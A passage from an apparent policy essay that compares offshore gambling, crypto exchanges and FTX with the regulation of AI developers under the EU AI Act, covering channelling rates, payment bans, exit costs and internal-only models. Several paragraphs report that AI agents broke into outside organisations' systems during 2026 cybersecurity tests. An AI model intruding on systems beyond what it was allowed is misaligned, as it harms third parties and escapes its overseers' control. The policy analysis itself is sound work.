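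These gaps do not show that offshore sites cause the harm. People who gamble very often are more likely both to develop problems and to try many sites. A problem may also begin before the gambler goes offshore. A man might lose control of his betting on a licensed site, bar himself through GamStop and then open an account abroad. A survey would count him as an offshore gambler with a high score. The offshore site may still have made his problem worse by letting him gamble again.

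Hagfors and colleagues found that each extra point on the index went with 46% higher odds of gambling offshore, after allowing for age, sex, motives, spending and how often people gambled. They interviewed each person only once and accept that they cannot tell cause from effect. Their calculation uses people's problems to predict where they gamble, so it does not estimate how offshore gambling affects them. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow people from before they first used an offshore site.

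There is better evidence that access to gambling can cause harm in general. As slot machines disappeared from Norway, calls to the country's gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, while the industry's revenue fell by a third. This suggests that closing an offshore site could help some of its heaviest users if they did not switch to another.

Offshore customers can also lose money in ways that have nothing to do with addiction. The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, describes complaints from British customers of unlicensed sites. One said they had lost £60,000 without knowing that the site was unlicensed, and another said they could not withdraw £6,000 in winnings. A site called Gransino allegedly deleted a customer's account after a complaint about withdrawals. These are individual allegations and do not show how common such losses are. Firms with a British licence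 must, as a condition of that licence, offer customers an independent service for resolving disputes like these.

### Chinese traders after the bans

China's crypto bans did more to change how residents traded than to stop them from trading. After China closed its domestic exchanges in 2017, the yuan's share of global bitcoin trading fell from more than 90% to less than 1%, according to the country's central bank. But that figure counts only trades in yuan. Many residents bought tokens linked to the US dollar from other individuals and used them to trade on foreign exchanges, and the figure excludes those trades.

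After China widened its crypto ban in September 2021, the exchange Huobi closed its mainland accounts, and Binance said it would limit its own mainland accounts to withdrawals. But in August 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal Binance figures, that users in China had traded about $90 billion on the exchange in a single month. This made China Binance's largest market, with around 900,000 active users. Binance replied that its website was blocked in China. Chainalysis, which traces crypto transactions, estimated that people in China received about $86 billion in crypto between July 2022 and June 2023, more than people did in Hong Kong, where trading is legal.

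The two figures measure different things, and both are uncertain. Trading volume counts the same money every time it changes hands, while Chainalysis's estimate relies partly on web traffic, which can put users in the wrong country if they hide their location. Neither figure shows how much Chinese residents would have traded without a ban. But both are far too large for the ban to have ended trading.

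Chinese traders also lost legal protection. The 2021 notice warned that they would bear their own losses and that courts might not uphold their contracts.

### FTX and its customers

FTX was an offshore crypto exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm called Alameda Research. Alameda secretly borrowed FTX customers' deposits and spent much of the money on investments, loans and political donations. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's weak finances. Customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days, and then FTX stopped paying withdrawals. The managers who took over later calculated that FTX had misused $8.7 billion of customers' money. A New York court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

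The Bahamas had a law for crypto exchanges, and its securities regulator registered one FTX subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, in September 2021. But the main exchange company had its legal seat in Antigua and Barbuda, and Alameda was a separate business. The regulator did not discover the missing money in the 14 months after it registered the subsidiary. It acted quickly once withdrawals stopped. On 10 November 2022, the day before the group filed for bankruptcy in the United States, it froze the subsidiary's assets and asked a court to appoint a liquidator.

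The American bankruptcy recovered far more than expected, partly through luck. Crypto prices rose, and a stake in Anthropic bought for $500 million sold for about $1.3 billion. In October 2024 a judge approved a plan to repay customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, with interest. Payments began in February 2025. Most customers had claims of $50,000 or less and received about 119% of what their accounts were worth that day. Customers of the main exchange with larger claims had received 78% by the end of September 2025.

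"Full repayment" overstates what customers received. The plan valued a bitcoin at $16,871, but the market price was about $96,000 when payments began. A customer who had held one bitcoin therefore received around $20,000, roughly a fifth of its market value at that time.

Customers in China nearly did worse, because a ban meant to protect people from crypto losses almost stopped them from being repaid. In July 2025 the trust repaying creditors asked the court to let it withhold money from people in 49 countries with restrictive crypto laws. Chinese residents held 82% of the claims at stake, by value. The trust withdrew the request in November after creditors objected.

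Some customers of separately regulated FTX companies fared much better than other FTX customers. Japanese law required exchanges to keep customers' assets apart from their own and to hold almost all crypto offline. FTX Japan's customers could withdraw their money from 21 February 2023, about two years before the first payments to other customers, even though the company was part of the group's bankruptcy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission also required LedgerX, an American derivatives exchange that FTX owned, to keep customers' money separate. LedgerX stayed out of the bankruptcy and kept operating until FTX's new managers sold it.

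A local licence did not guarantee that customers would do well. FTX US held money-transmission licences in many American states and still went bankrupt with its parent. Some customers of the group's company in Cyprus, which had a European investment licence, waited until 2025 for their money. The Japanese and American derivatives customers did well because regulators had kept their assets out of the parent company's reach before the group collapsed.

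### Harm to people who are not customers

Bettors and traders open accounts in the hope of a gain and could stay away, but their choice is often not fully free or informed. Addiction weakens people's control, some gamblers do not know that a site is illegal, and no FTX customer agreed to lend money to Alameda. By contrast, the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would mostly be people who had never used the model and could not have avoided the risk by choosing a safer developer.

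The distinction between harm to users and harm to others is not absolute, since a gambler's family can lose its home and an AI model can give its own users bad medical advice. For harm to users, much of the betting and crypto record applies to AI. Most people and businesses would probably keep using supervised AI models if they were good and easy to use, as Norwegians did with licensed games. Many would also use unsupervised foreign models, because having both costs little. The poker players' figure of $1.83 an hour does not apply to AI, but a business that fears lawsuits or data leaks may also pay extra for a supervised product.

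Which customers leave matters more for AI than for betting. Some British gamblers went offshore because a safeguard had stopped them at home. People who can't get help with an attack from a supervised model have the same reason to look elsewhere. A gambling regulator can call it a success if licensed firms take 95% of the market. With AI, the other 5% could include the few people who want to cause a catastrophe, so an AI regulator also needs to know what the unsupervised models can do.

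Customers also provide warnings that the public cannot. Gamblers complain when a site keeps their winnings, and FTX's customers exposed its missing money when many of them tried to withdraw at once. People who live near a laboratory or depend on a power grid have no account with the AI developer and usually no way of knowing that its model is dangerous. A regulator has to look for that danger through inspections, tests and reports from staff.

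A rule like the one that protected FTX's customers in Japan would help AI customers in a similar way. A country could require a developer's local subsidiary to keep users' data and prepaid fees separate, and the rule might still work if the parent company failed or left. It would not help the victims of an attack, because their safety is not an asset that a subsidiary can hold separately. A bankruptcy court also could not make good their losses years later, as one partly did for FTX's customers.

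The weakness of the Bahamian arrangement applies more directly to AI developers. The regulator there supervised one subsidiary while the danger built up elsewhere in the group. A country that hosts only an AI developer's sales office would have the same problem. It could inspect contracts and customer records, but it would see little of the training and internal deployment abroad.

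## Tying the rules to the market a developer sells in

A government can regulate companies that are based in its country or that serve customers there. Rules tied to where a company is based are easier to enforce, since local courts can reach its staff, bank accounts and servers. But a company can escape these rules by moving, and the companies that stay must then compete with those that left. Rules tied to customers remove the incentive to move, because a company has the same duties wherever it is based, as long as it serves customers in the country.

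Rules tied to the market a developer sells in have two weaknesses. The regulator has to deal with companies whose staff and assets are abroad, and it can usually control only what a company does in order to sell in that market. Britain has tried regulating the same industry both by where companies sell and by where they are based.

### Britain's switch in 2014

Under the Gambling Act 2005, an online betting firm needed a British licence only if it kept gambling equipment in Britain. Firms in Gibraltar, Malta and a few approved territories could advertise to British customers under their local licences. They also avoided Britain's duty of 15% of gross profits, while Gibraltar charged 1%, capped at £425,000 a year. William Hill and Ladbrokes moved their online businesses to Gibraltar in 2009, and Betfair followed in 2011. British customers then did most of their online gambling with firms that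 the British regulator did not license.

Parliament changed the test with the Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014. From 1 November 2014, a firm needed a British licence if people in Britain used its online gambling, wherever it kept its equipment. A month later, the 15% duty began to apply to profits from British customers, wherever the firm was based.

A bookmaker in Gibraltar or Malta could keep its offices and its local licence, but it now also answered to a British regulator. It had to follow British rules on age checks and complaints, report suspicious betting and buy its gambling software from suppliers with a British licence. Without a British licence of its own, it could no longer advertise legally in Britain.

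Gibraltar's gambling trade association challenged the licensing law in the High Court and lost in October 2014. It also challenged the tax, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain and Gibraltar counted as a single member state under the EU's rules on the freedom to provide services, so the firms could not rely on those rules.

Most large firms took British licences and stayed where they were, among them William Hill and 888 in Gibraltar and Unibet in Malta. Some gave up their British customers instead, including the bookmaker Pinnacle.

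The licence gave the regulator power over conduct abroad. In 2017, 888 agreed to pay £7.8 million after more than 7,000 people who had barred themselves from gambling could still use their accounts. Britain also raised the duty on online casino games to 21% in 2019 and to 40% in April 2026, and a firm could not have avoided either increase by relocating.

Britain had advantages that other countries may lack. Its market was large, and several of the leading firms were listed in London and had reputations to protect. Frontier AI developers resemble those firms more than anonymous casino sites, since they sell to large companies and governments that would hesitate to buy from a supplier operating illegally.

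### Channelling rates across Europe

EU countries had less freedom to copy Britain. *Strengthening channeling policy* (Järvinen-Tassopoulos, Marionneau and Egerer, 2024) explains that EU law protects the freedom to provide services across borders, so a member state must show that any restriction is justified and proportionate. Many countries found their state monopolies hard to defend under these rules and replaced them with licences open to firms from other member states. A country may still require its own licence. The Netherlands prohibits firms from offering online gambling without a Dutch licence, even if they are licensed elsewhere in the EU, according to Chambers' legal guide *Gaming Law 2025* (2025).

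*Channelling and taxation in European online gambling markets* (Marionneau, Matteucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the best overview of the results. It collects estimates for the 27 EU countries, Britain and Norway. The table gives the average channelling rate, with each country counting equally.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online betting** | 42.2% | 58.0% | 64.9% |
| **Online casino games** | 24.2% | 40.5% | 55.1% |

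Licensed firms gained share mostly because the licensed market grew. After adjusting for inflation, licensed revenue rose by more than 140% between 2015 and 2021, while offshore revenue also rose, by 4% for betting and 37% for casino games.

Part of the change also comes from reclassification. In 2015 some countries had no licences for certain types of online gambling, so their channelling rate was zero by definition. When such a country introduced licences and a Maltese firm obtained one, all of that firm's local revenue was counted as licensed instead of offshore. Customers may not have noticed any difference, but the regulator could now set conditions for the firm, which is the main purpose of a point-of-consumption rule.

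### Whether higher taxes drive customers offshore

Gambling companies often warn that heavy taxes will push customers to illegal sites, and two industry-funded reports supported this claim. One, written by Copenhagen Economics in 2015 for a Swedish trade association, recommended a tax of 15% to 20% of gross gambling revenue and predicted that a higher rate would lower both channelling and tax income. The other, funded by the Danish online gambling industry, predicted that raising Denmark's tax from 20% to 28% would cut its channelling rate from 84% to 76%. Each report compared only six countries.

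Marionneau and colleagues tested the claim on more countries with a linear regression:

channelling rate = α + β × tax rate + γ × other factors + error

For betting in 2018, β was about +3.1, whereas the industry's claim implies a negative value. A country whose tax was one percentage point higher had, on average, a channelling rate about three points higher. The relationship was weaker in 2021 and disappeared once the researchers allowed for economic conditions. For casino games, they found no relationship in either year. When they fitted a curve instead of a straight line for betting, channelling peaked at tax rates between 28% and 37%, well above the level Copenhagen Economics recommended.

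These results are too weak to show that high taxes are harmless. The regressions had to exclude monopolies and countries that tax turnover, leaving between 14 and 20 countries in each. Causation could also run the other way, because a government whose licensed firms already dominate can more safely raise their taxes. The channelling rates come from H2 Gambling Capital, which does not publish its full method and also produced the Danish industry's report.

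Denmark is the most direct test because it raised its tax to 28%. Its channelling rate stayed stable, and increased for betting. But the tax rose in 2021 and the data end that year, so they would not show a slower effect. The study does establish that the industry's warning had little evidence behind it. An AI regulator who hears that a new duty will drive customers to foreign models should ask for evidence from more than a handful of chosen countries.

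### The Dutch decline

The Netherlands opened its online gambling market in October 2021 and then tightened its rules several times. It banned gambling sponsorship of television programmes and events in July 2024. In October 2024 it limited net deposits to €300 a month for people under 24 and €700 for everyone else, unless a player proved they could afford more. The gambling tax rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later.

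Licensed gambling revenue in the Netherlands fell from €697 million in the second half of 2024 to €600 million in the first half of 2025. The regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, attributed the fall to the player-protection rules. Chambers put the licensed share of online revenue at about 50% in 2024, after a sharp decline. In September 2026 the regulator's chair, Michel Groothuizen, called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator could beat a cross-border black market (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Chairman*).

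The size of the decline is uncertain, because the regulator has repeatedly revised its estimates:

| Published | Period | Licensed share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | January to April 2025 | 51% |
| **Spring 2026** | First half of 2025 | 56% |
| **Spring 2026** | Second half of 2025 | 53% |
| **October 2026** | All of 2024 | 54% |
| **October 2026** | All of 2025 | 59% |

In *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt*, an August 2025 report on the tax rise, the Dutch regulator Kansspelautoriteit expected illegal sites to take €1.2 billion that year. Its spring figures, in *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), exclude three illegal sites it suspected of manipulating the search volumes it uses to estimate illegal revenue. The latest figures are in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026). A licensed share of 59% implies about €840 million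 in illegal revenue.

So the licensed share may have risen in 2025, the first full year of deposit limits. That would weaken the claim that the limits are making the black market grow. The low share has four possible explanations, some better supported than others.

One explanation is that the limits drove heavy gamblers to illegal sites. Licensed revenue fell when the limits began, which fits this explanation, but it would also have fallen if people had stayed and lost less money. The average loss per licensed player dropped from €160 a month in early 2024 to €117 a year later, which was the purpose of the rules. Lower losses at licensed sites reduce the channelling rate even if nobody moves to illegal sites. If illegal sites took a constant €500 million every six months, the fall in licensed revenue from €697 million to €600 million would alone lower the licensed share from 58% to 55%.

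The limit applies separately at each licensed firm, so many players who reached it could also move to another one, which was easier than using an illegal site. The average player used 3.2 licensed sites in late 2025, up from 2.8 a year earlier, and Kansspelautoriteit suspects that some players were getting around the limits by using several. Still, the number of people who used only illegal sites appears to have grown, so some players probably did leave the licensed market.

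Tax is a weaker explanation. *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (Kansspelautoriteit and Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a joint study by the regulator and the finance ministry, found that licensed revenue stayed fairly stable after the first tax rise and that channelling had begun to fall before it. The government had hoped to raise an extra €108 million in tax in 2025 but received about €2 million, mainly because taxable revenue had shrunk. Three licensed firms that announced their departure gave the tax as one of their reasons. The study could not separate the effects of the tax from those of the other changes.

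Illegal gambling may also have been growing for reasons unrelated to Dutch policy, such as payment in crypto. In the regulator's corrected data, illegal revenue grew steadily, as in earlier years, with no sudden jump in October 2024. But such causes cannot explain why Dutch licensed revenue stood still in 2025 while the EU's licensed online market grew by 11%, so Dutch rules must have played some part.

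The remaining explanation is faulty measurement. Between 91% and 95% of Dutch online gamblers used licensed sites in late 2025, depending on how you count people who also used illegal ones. If illegal sites took almost half the money, their customers must have lost, on average, roughly nine times as much each month as customers of licensed sites. Heavy gamblers do favour illegal sites, but the count of illegal players may also be too low, because it comes from a panel with only about 300 online gamblers.

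On balance, the protections reduced losses but pushed a minority of players offshore, and nobody can reliably say how large that minority was. Licensing also gave the Netherlands little power over firms that never applied for a licence. Groothuizen says the regulator hardly ever collects its fines on illegal operators (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google*).

The tax study and the Dutch case suggest a distinction between rules that raise a firm's costs but leave the product much the same, as a tax does, and rules that change what the customer can do, as a deposit limit does. Most duties in current AI laws, such as risk assessments and incident reports, are like the tax, and customers would barely notice them. A rule that made models refuse more requests or check users' identities would be more like the deposit limit, and some users would look for a model without it.

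### Crypto exchanges and the European licence

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) applied a customer-based rule to an industry whose firms had often avoided having a home country. Since 30 December 2024, a firm has needed authorisation from one member state to offer crypto services in the EU, and it can then serve all 27. Firms that already operated legally under national rules could continue for up to 18 months while they applied, though some countries allowed less time.

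Most of the large exchanges applied for authorisation. OKX and Crypto.com obtained it in Malta, Bybit in Austria, Kraken in Ireland and Coinbase in Luxembourg. Binance, which once said it had no headquarters, applied in Greece. To keep its European customers, it had to set up a company that a European regulator could inspect.

Others decided that Europe was not worth the cost. Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked token, did not seek European authorisation for the token and moved its headquarters to El Salvador in early 2025. Coinbase removed the token for its European customers in December 2024, and Binance did the same at the end of March 2025, because both wanted to protect their own position in the EU. The EU could therefore restrict Tether's product without direct power over the company. Gemini, an American exchange, obtained a Maltese licence in August 2025 but announced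 six months later that it would leave the EU, Britain and Australia and cut a quarter of its staff.

When the last transitional permissions expired on 1 July 2026, exchanges without authorisation had to stop serving EU customers, except those who approached them entirely on their own initiative. This exception exists in much of financial law and is easy to abuse, since a foreign exchange can claim that any customer came to it unprompted.

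MiCA also revived competition between countries to host exchanges, this time within the EU. An exchange can choose which member state authorises it, and in July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority found that Malta had not examined one applicant thoroughly enough. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the European Commission supervises their developers itself.

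### What the EU can do to an AI developer

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the EU market, which includes offering it free of charge in the course of business. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, who keeps the technical documents and answers the Commission's questions. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

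British gambling law requires a betting firm to obtain a licence before it sells, but the Act lets these developers release a model without one, and the Commission has to find any breach afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

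Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first to face these powers. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents from both companies broke into the systems of outside organisations. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

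### What leaving the EU would cost

A developer that dislikes the rules can compare the cost of staying with the cost of leaving. Let R be its worldwide annual revenue, s the share that comes from the EU, m the part of that revenue left after the cost of serving those customers, C the yearly cost of compliance and p the chance of a maximum fine in a given year. Leaving saves money only if:

C + p × 0.03 × R > s × m × R

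Suppose a developer earns €40 billion a year, 15% of it in the EU, and keeps half of its EU revenue after paying for compute and support. Leaving the EU market would cost it €3 billion a year, while the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. Even if the developer expected that fine every year, it would do better to stay as long as compliance cost less than €1.8 billion a year.

The calculation can come out differently for a company with other large businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024 in its annual securities filing, including $102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be $10.5 billion. Abandoning the region would cost up to ten times as much in revenue every year. But Google could withdraw its Gemini models from the EU and keep selling search advertising there, losing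 only what Gemini earns. If that were less than the possible fine, withdrawal might look attractive. It becomes harder to withdraw Gemini without damaging search as Google builds the models into its search engine.

A regulator should ask the developer directly for its EU revenue, because published accounts may not show it. American accounting rules require a listed company to report domestic and foreign revenue separately, but to name an individual country only where the amount is material. Alphabet's regional figure also includes Britain, Switzerland and the Gulf states. A developer that leaves still owes any fine for earlier breaches, though the fine may be harder to collect.

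The same arithmetic shows why fines may not be enough. A developer that would have to spend €2 billion a year to comply might prefer to stay, break the rules and risk a €1.2 billion fine. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger threat because it puts the whole €3 billion at stake.

### Models that never reach the market

A regulator that relies on market access has the least power over a model that a developer uses only internally. If the developer never places the model on the EU market, the duties that depend on a sale may never apply, however dangerous the model is.

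The dispute over the 2026 break-ins is about the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exemption leaves the Commission without authority over the cybersecurity tests. They have a reasonable case for any model that was still unreleased, because lawmakers wanted developers to be free to look for dangerous behaviour before release. Developers might test less if every bad result could lead to a fine.

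The other side can reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked real organisations, and the victims suffered the same harm as they would have from a released product. But the Act defines such testing as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data on a system's intended purpose. A developer that meant to run a simulation but connected it to the internet by mistake can argue that it never set out to test in the real world. That reading would oddly impose more duties on a developer that carefully planned a real-world test than on one that carried one out by accident.

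The Commission has a stronger position if the model was already on sale. The developer then has continuing duties to manage systemic risks and report serious incidents, and these duties probably cover internal tests of the same model. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this during training. This gives the Commission some early warning, but only about models the Act covers.

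Whether an internal model counts as being on the market depends largely on which internal processes are "essential" to a product under Recital 97. A model that writes the code for a developer's commercial product, or generates its training data, could well be essential to that product. A developer would reply that companies make their products with many internal tools that nobody regards as being on the market. No court has decided the question.

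Overseeing models that are never sold became a more pressing problem in November 2026. Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Internal use has clear benefits, because criminals cannot buy access to the model and the developer can watch a few thousand users more closely than a billion. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Such a model may work on the company's own research and computer systems, where a failure could be especially serious, and outsiders would have less chance to discover its faults.

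A rule tied to sales can make this problem worse. Testing, reporting and possible fines make a release more expensive, which makes internal use more attractive, particularly if the model can speed up the developer's own research. Betting offers no close parallel, because a casino game doesn't make money or cause harm until people outside the company play it.

Governments could attach conditions to a whole company when it sells anything in their market. Britain's Gambling Commission already does something similar on a small scale by requiring licensed firms to report which other countries provide a significant share of their group's revenue. The EU could similarly require any developer that sells a model there to report on the more capable models it uses internally, wherever it runs them, and to let inspectors examine them. California's SB 53 comes close by asking large developers for summaries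 of the risks of internal use.

The more a developer wants to keep selling in a market, the more effective such a condition would be. The invented company above would give up €3 billion a year by leaving the EU, so it would probably accept inspections that cost far less. It might refuse them if it believed that an internal model would soon be worth much more than its European sales, or if its home government forbade it to show the model to foreign inspectors.

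## Cutting off payments and finance

A company that refuses a country's conditions may still want money from people who live there, and it usually needs banks and card networks to collect it. The country can revoke those intermediaries' licences, so governments have ordered them to stop paying offshore gambling sites. The best-documented attempt is the United States' 2006 payment ban. It drove out the publicly listed poker companies, but privately owned rivals took over their American players and kept them until prosecutors charged the rivals' managers in 2011.

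### Who handles a payment

When someone pays a foreign betting site by card, the site sends the card details to a payment processor, which works with the site's own bank. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard forwards the request to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it. The customer can instead move money into an e-wallet such as PayPal and pay the site from there. The customer's bank may then see only a payment to the wallet company.

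The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of October 2006 made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept payments for unlawful online bets. It also required regulators to write a rule for financial companies, and they finished it in November 2008. The Federal Reserve's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling*, a guide for small firms, describes what each company in the payment chain must do.

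| Company | What the US rule asks of it |
|---|---|
| **Card network** | Run a system of codes that identifies online gambling payments |
| **Bank that issued the card** | Refuse payments whose codes suggest an illegal online bet |
| **The gambling firm's bank or processor** | Check what its business customers do, and act if it learns that one takes illegal bets |
| **Money-transfer company that works online** | Make the same checks on its own business customers |
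| **The gambler's bank, for transfers and cheques** | Usually nothing |

An online gambling business must show its bank an American licence or a lawyer's reasoned opinion that its work is legal. It also needs an outside certificate that its systems keep out minors and people outside the permitted states. The law protects a bank from lawsuits if it refuses a payment it reasonably believes to be illegal, so a bank in doubt has good reason to refuse.

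The rule had two weaknesses. For transfers and cheques, it relied on the bank that served the gambling firm, so it had little effect if that bank was abroad. It also left banks to work out which firms were illegal. The law defined unlawful online gambling as bets that other federal or state laws prohibited, and players and poker companies disputed that this covered poker.

### Listed firms left and private firms took over

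Congress passed the Act on Saturday, 30 September 2006. By Monday, PartyGaming and 888, both listed in London, had said they would suspend their American business if President Bush signed it (The Irish Times, *Bill hits gaming sector for €6bn*). The other listed firms followed. *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S* (Rose, 2010) estimates that online gambling companies lost $8 billion in market value in a day. PartyGaming lost 58% of its market value.

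These firms left two years before the bank rule existed, so blocked payments cannot explain their decision. They could no longer tell investors that the law was unclear, and openly serving Americans would have put their stock-market listings at risk.

The first effects were large. Visits to the ten biggest gambling sites dropped by 56% in October, and PartyPoker, PartyGaming's main site, fell from 7.5 million users to 2.5 million. Slater (2006), in *Online Poker Playing Halved in October*, took these figures from a company that tracked web use, and predicted that many players would move to sites that still accepted them.

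Some players had already begun to move. Card Player's *Poker Site Stances on Act Show in Weekend Tourneys* reported that just over a week after the vote, PartyPoker's main Sunday tournament had almost 500 fewer entrants than the week before, while two sites that planned to stay gained players. Absolute Poker, a private company, announced that it would keep its American customers because, it said, Congress had no control over its payments.

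By 2010, two private companies, PokerStars and Full Tilt, had about 40% and 20% of the world's online poker players, while PartyPoker had 6%, according to University of Hamburg figures. In *The Market for Online Poker*, Fiedler and Wilcke (2012) tracked 4.6 million poker accounts from September 2009 to March 2010 and estimated that the United States was still the largest market, with about 1.43 million active players and $973 million in revenue, or roughly $680 per player.

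The University of Hamburg's *The Market for Onlinepoker* also compared countries and found that the legal situation did not seem to affect the size of the market. But its data ended before June 2010, when American banks first had to comply with the payment rule, so they describe a market in which gambling firms were breaking the law and banks were not yet required to stop them.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011) describes American banks and card issuers as "largely unwilling" to process the poker companies' payments. Prosecutors alleged that the companies disguised what the payments were for. By late 2009 banks had discovered and closed many of the accounts used for this, and the companies then allegedly persuaded a few small banks in financial trouble to process payments by arranging investments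 in them. The ban failed even though most banks obeyed it, because the poker companies needed only a few willing banks.

### The 2011 indictments

On 15 April 2011, prosecutors in New York charged 11 people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker, and sued the companies for at least $3 billion. A court froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and the government seized five of the companies' web addresses. According to the Associated Press report *Prosecutions turn online poker into a shaky bet* (Garcia, 2011), this was the first time the government had used the 2006 law against the operators of poker sites.

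PokerStars and Full Tilt stopped offering real-money games to Americans within days. The number of people playing for money worldwide at any moment fell from more than 77,000 to just over 60,000, a drop of 22% in a week. Traffic fell by 24% at PokerStars, 49% at Full Tilt and 45% on the network that included Absolute Poker. Some smaller sites stayed open to Americans and grew, but they gained far fewer players than the others lost.

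In Fiedler and Wilcke's data, Americans made up 24% of the world's players and produced 27% of the revenue. A worldwide fall of 22% is therefore close to what would happen if nearly all Americans stopped playing. The comparison is rough, because some foreign players may also have quit because they worried about their deposits, and one week of data is weak evidence of where people played a year later.

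Offshore gambling as a whole did recover. *Incentive-Compatible Solutions to Illicit Online Activity*, a paper from the think tank ICLE, cites an estimate that offshore firms took about 75% of American gambling revenue in the first half of 2024. The estimate comes from Yield Sec, a company that monitors illegal gambling. Such estimates are very uncertain, but they do not suggest that the 2011 case had a lasting effect on the wider market.

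### Who paid and who got their money back

PokerStars settled in July 2012 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to forfeit $547 million to the US government and to repay about $184 million that Full Tilt owed to players outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement Of Money Laundering And Forfeiture* (2012). In return, PokerStars received Full Tilt's assets and an end to the civil case.

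Full Tilt was short of money before the indictments. At the end of March 2011 it owed players about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank. It had told players that their deposits were safe, but had paid its owners more than $400 million. The frozen accounts helped expose the shortage but did not cause it.

PokerStars had to make the foreign players' balances available within 90 days. Full Tilt's American players, whom the law was supposed to protect, waited much longer because they had to claim from the government. The first 27,500 payments, worth about $76 million, went out on 28 February 2014, according to Ifrah Law's *$76 Million Distributed in Full Tilt Poker Restitution* (2014). By April 2017 the administrator had approved 44,320 of 53,220 claims and paid about $118 million, an average of roughly $2,700 per approved claim. Leftover money went towards repaying Absolute Poker's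 players, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Compensation Program For Absolute Poker Victim Players*.

Five days after the indictments, the U.S. Department of Justice let PokerStars and Full Tilt use their web addresses again so that American players could ask for refunds. PokerStars had the money to pay them, but Full Tilt did not.

Staying in the American market may well have been profitable for PokerStars, even after the $731 million settlement. If its share of American revenue matched its 40% share of players worldwide, it earned about $390 million a year there, so the settlement equaled less than two years' revenue. Its profit would have been lower than its revenue, but the settlement also bought it a competitor's business. PartyGaming left the American market in 2006 and still paid $105 million to settle claims from before it left.

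Firms that had obeyed the law resented this. David Farahi of Monarch Casino told EGR North America, a trade magazine, that the settlement set "a very bad precedent" if it let a company break the rules, build a large advantage and return later. PartyPoker returned to the United States in November 2013, when New Jersey opened its online market, and PokerStars followed in March 2016 under a new owner. Obeying the law gained PartyPoker a head start of just over two years, after PokerStars had spent more than four years taking its customers.

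### What the payment ban did and what the prosecutions did

The 2006 law changed which companies served Americans, but it did little to reduce the number who played, at least by 2010. Nobody knows how large the market would have been without it. The companies that left were those that published their accounts and answered to shareholders. Full Tilt, which took over some of their customers, was spending its players' deposits.

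Banks' refusals made the business harder and more expensive, and put the poker companies in much greater legal danger. The gambling charges carried up to five years in prison each, and a company could contest them by arguing that poker was a game of skill. But hiding the purpose of a payment from a bank is fraud whether or not poker is gambling, and conspiracy to commit bank and wire fraud carried up to 30 years. So the payment ban helped to produce the case that finally removed the companies.

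The charges, frozen accounts and seized web addresses all came on the same day in April 2011, so it is unclear which mattered most. For four and a half years before that, the firms that ignored the law grew at the expense of those that obeyed it. So a government that bans payments to AI developers should be ready to act against those that stay in its market as soon as others begin to leave.

### Norway's payment blocks and the move to crypto

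Norway has prohibited banks from processing payments for unlicensed gambling since 2010. Its gambling authority has ordered banks to block transactions and considers the measure effective. But it was slow to introduce, partly because officials had to handle bank account data, which raised privacy concerns.

The Norwegian surveys described earlier do not show whether the ban worked. Use of foreign sites barely changed while it was in force, but Norsk Tipping introduced its own online games in the same period.

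A 2023 review of research on gambling blocks found no study that had measured the effect of payment blocking, although roughly 30% of the countries in the European Economic Area used it. France's regulator had the power to block payments but had never used it. Foreign payment services and digital wallets make such blocks harder to apply.

Crypto makes payments harder to block because a customer can pay a site without using a bank or card network. Britain's Gambling Commission has found that illegal sites increasingly accept it. Most people still have to buy crypto before they can spend it, often from an exchange with a bank account, so a government can place duties on the exchange. It has much less influence over someone who already holds crypto in a private wallet.

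The Commission is also considering whether licensed firms should be able to take crypto. In February 2026 Tim Miller, one of its directors, said it was ready to explore a regulated route (Payment Expert, 2026). Britain's new rules for crypto firms should take effect in October 2027. If some gamblers use illegal sites mainly because they want to pay in crypto, letting licensed firms accept it could bring them back without loosening limits on play.

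### Britain's move from blocking payments to freezing funds

The Gambling Commission's study of bank records found that ordinary payments in Britain still reach illegal gambling sites. The Commission makes test purchases to look for the accounts behind these sites, and passes the banking details it finds to Visa and Mastercard. It is working on similar arrangements with PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay. This avoids one weakness of the American rule, which leaves payment companies to guess which accounts to act on.

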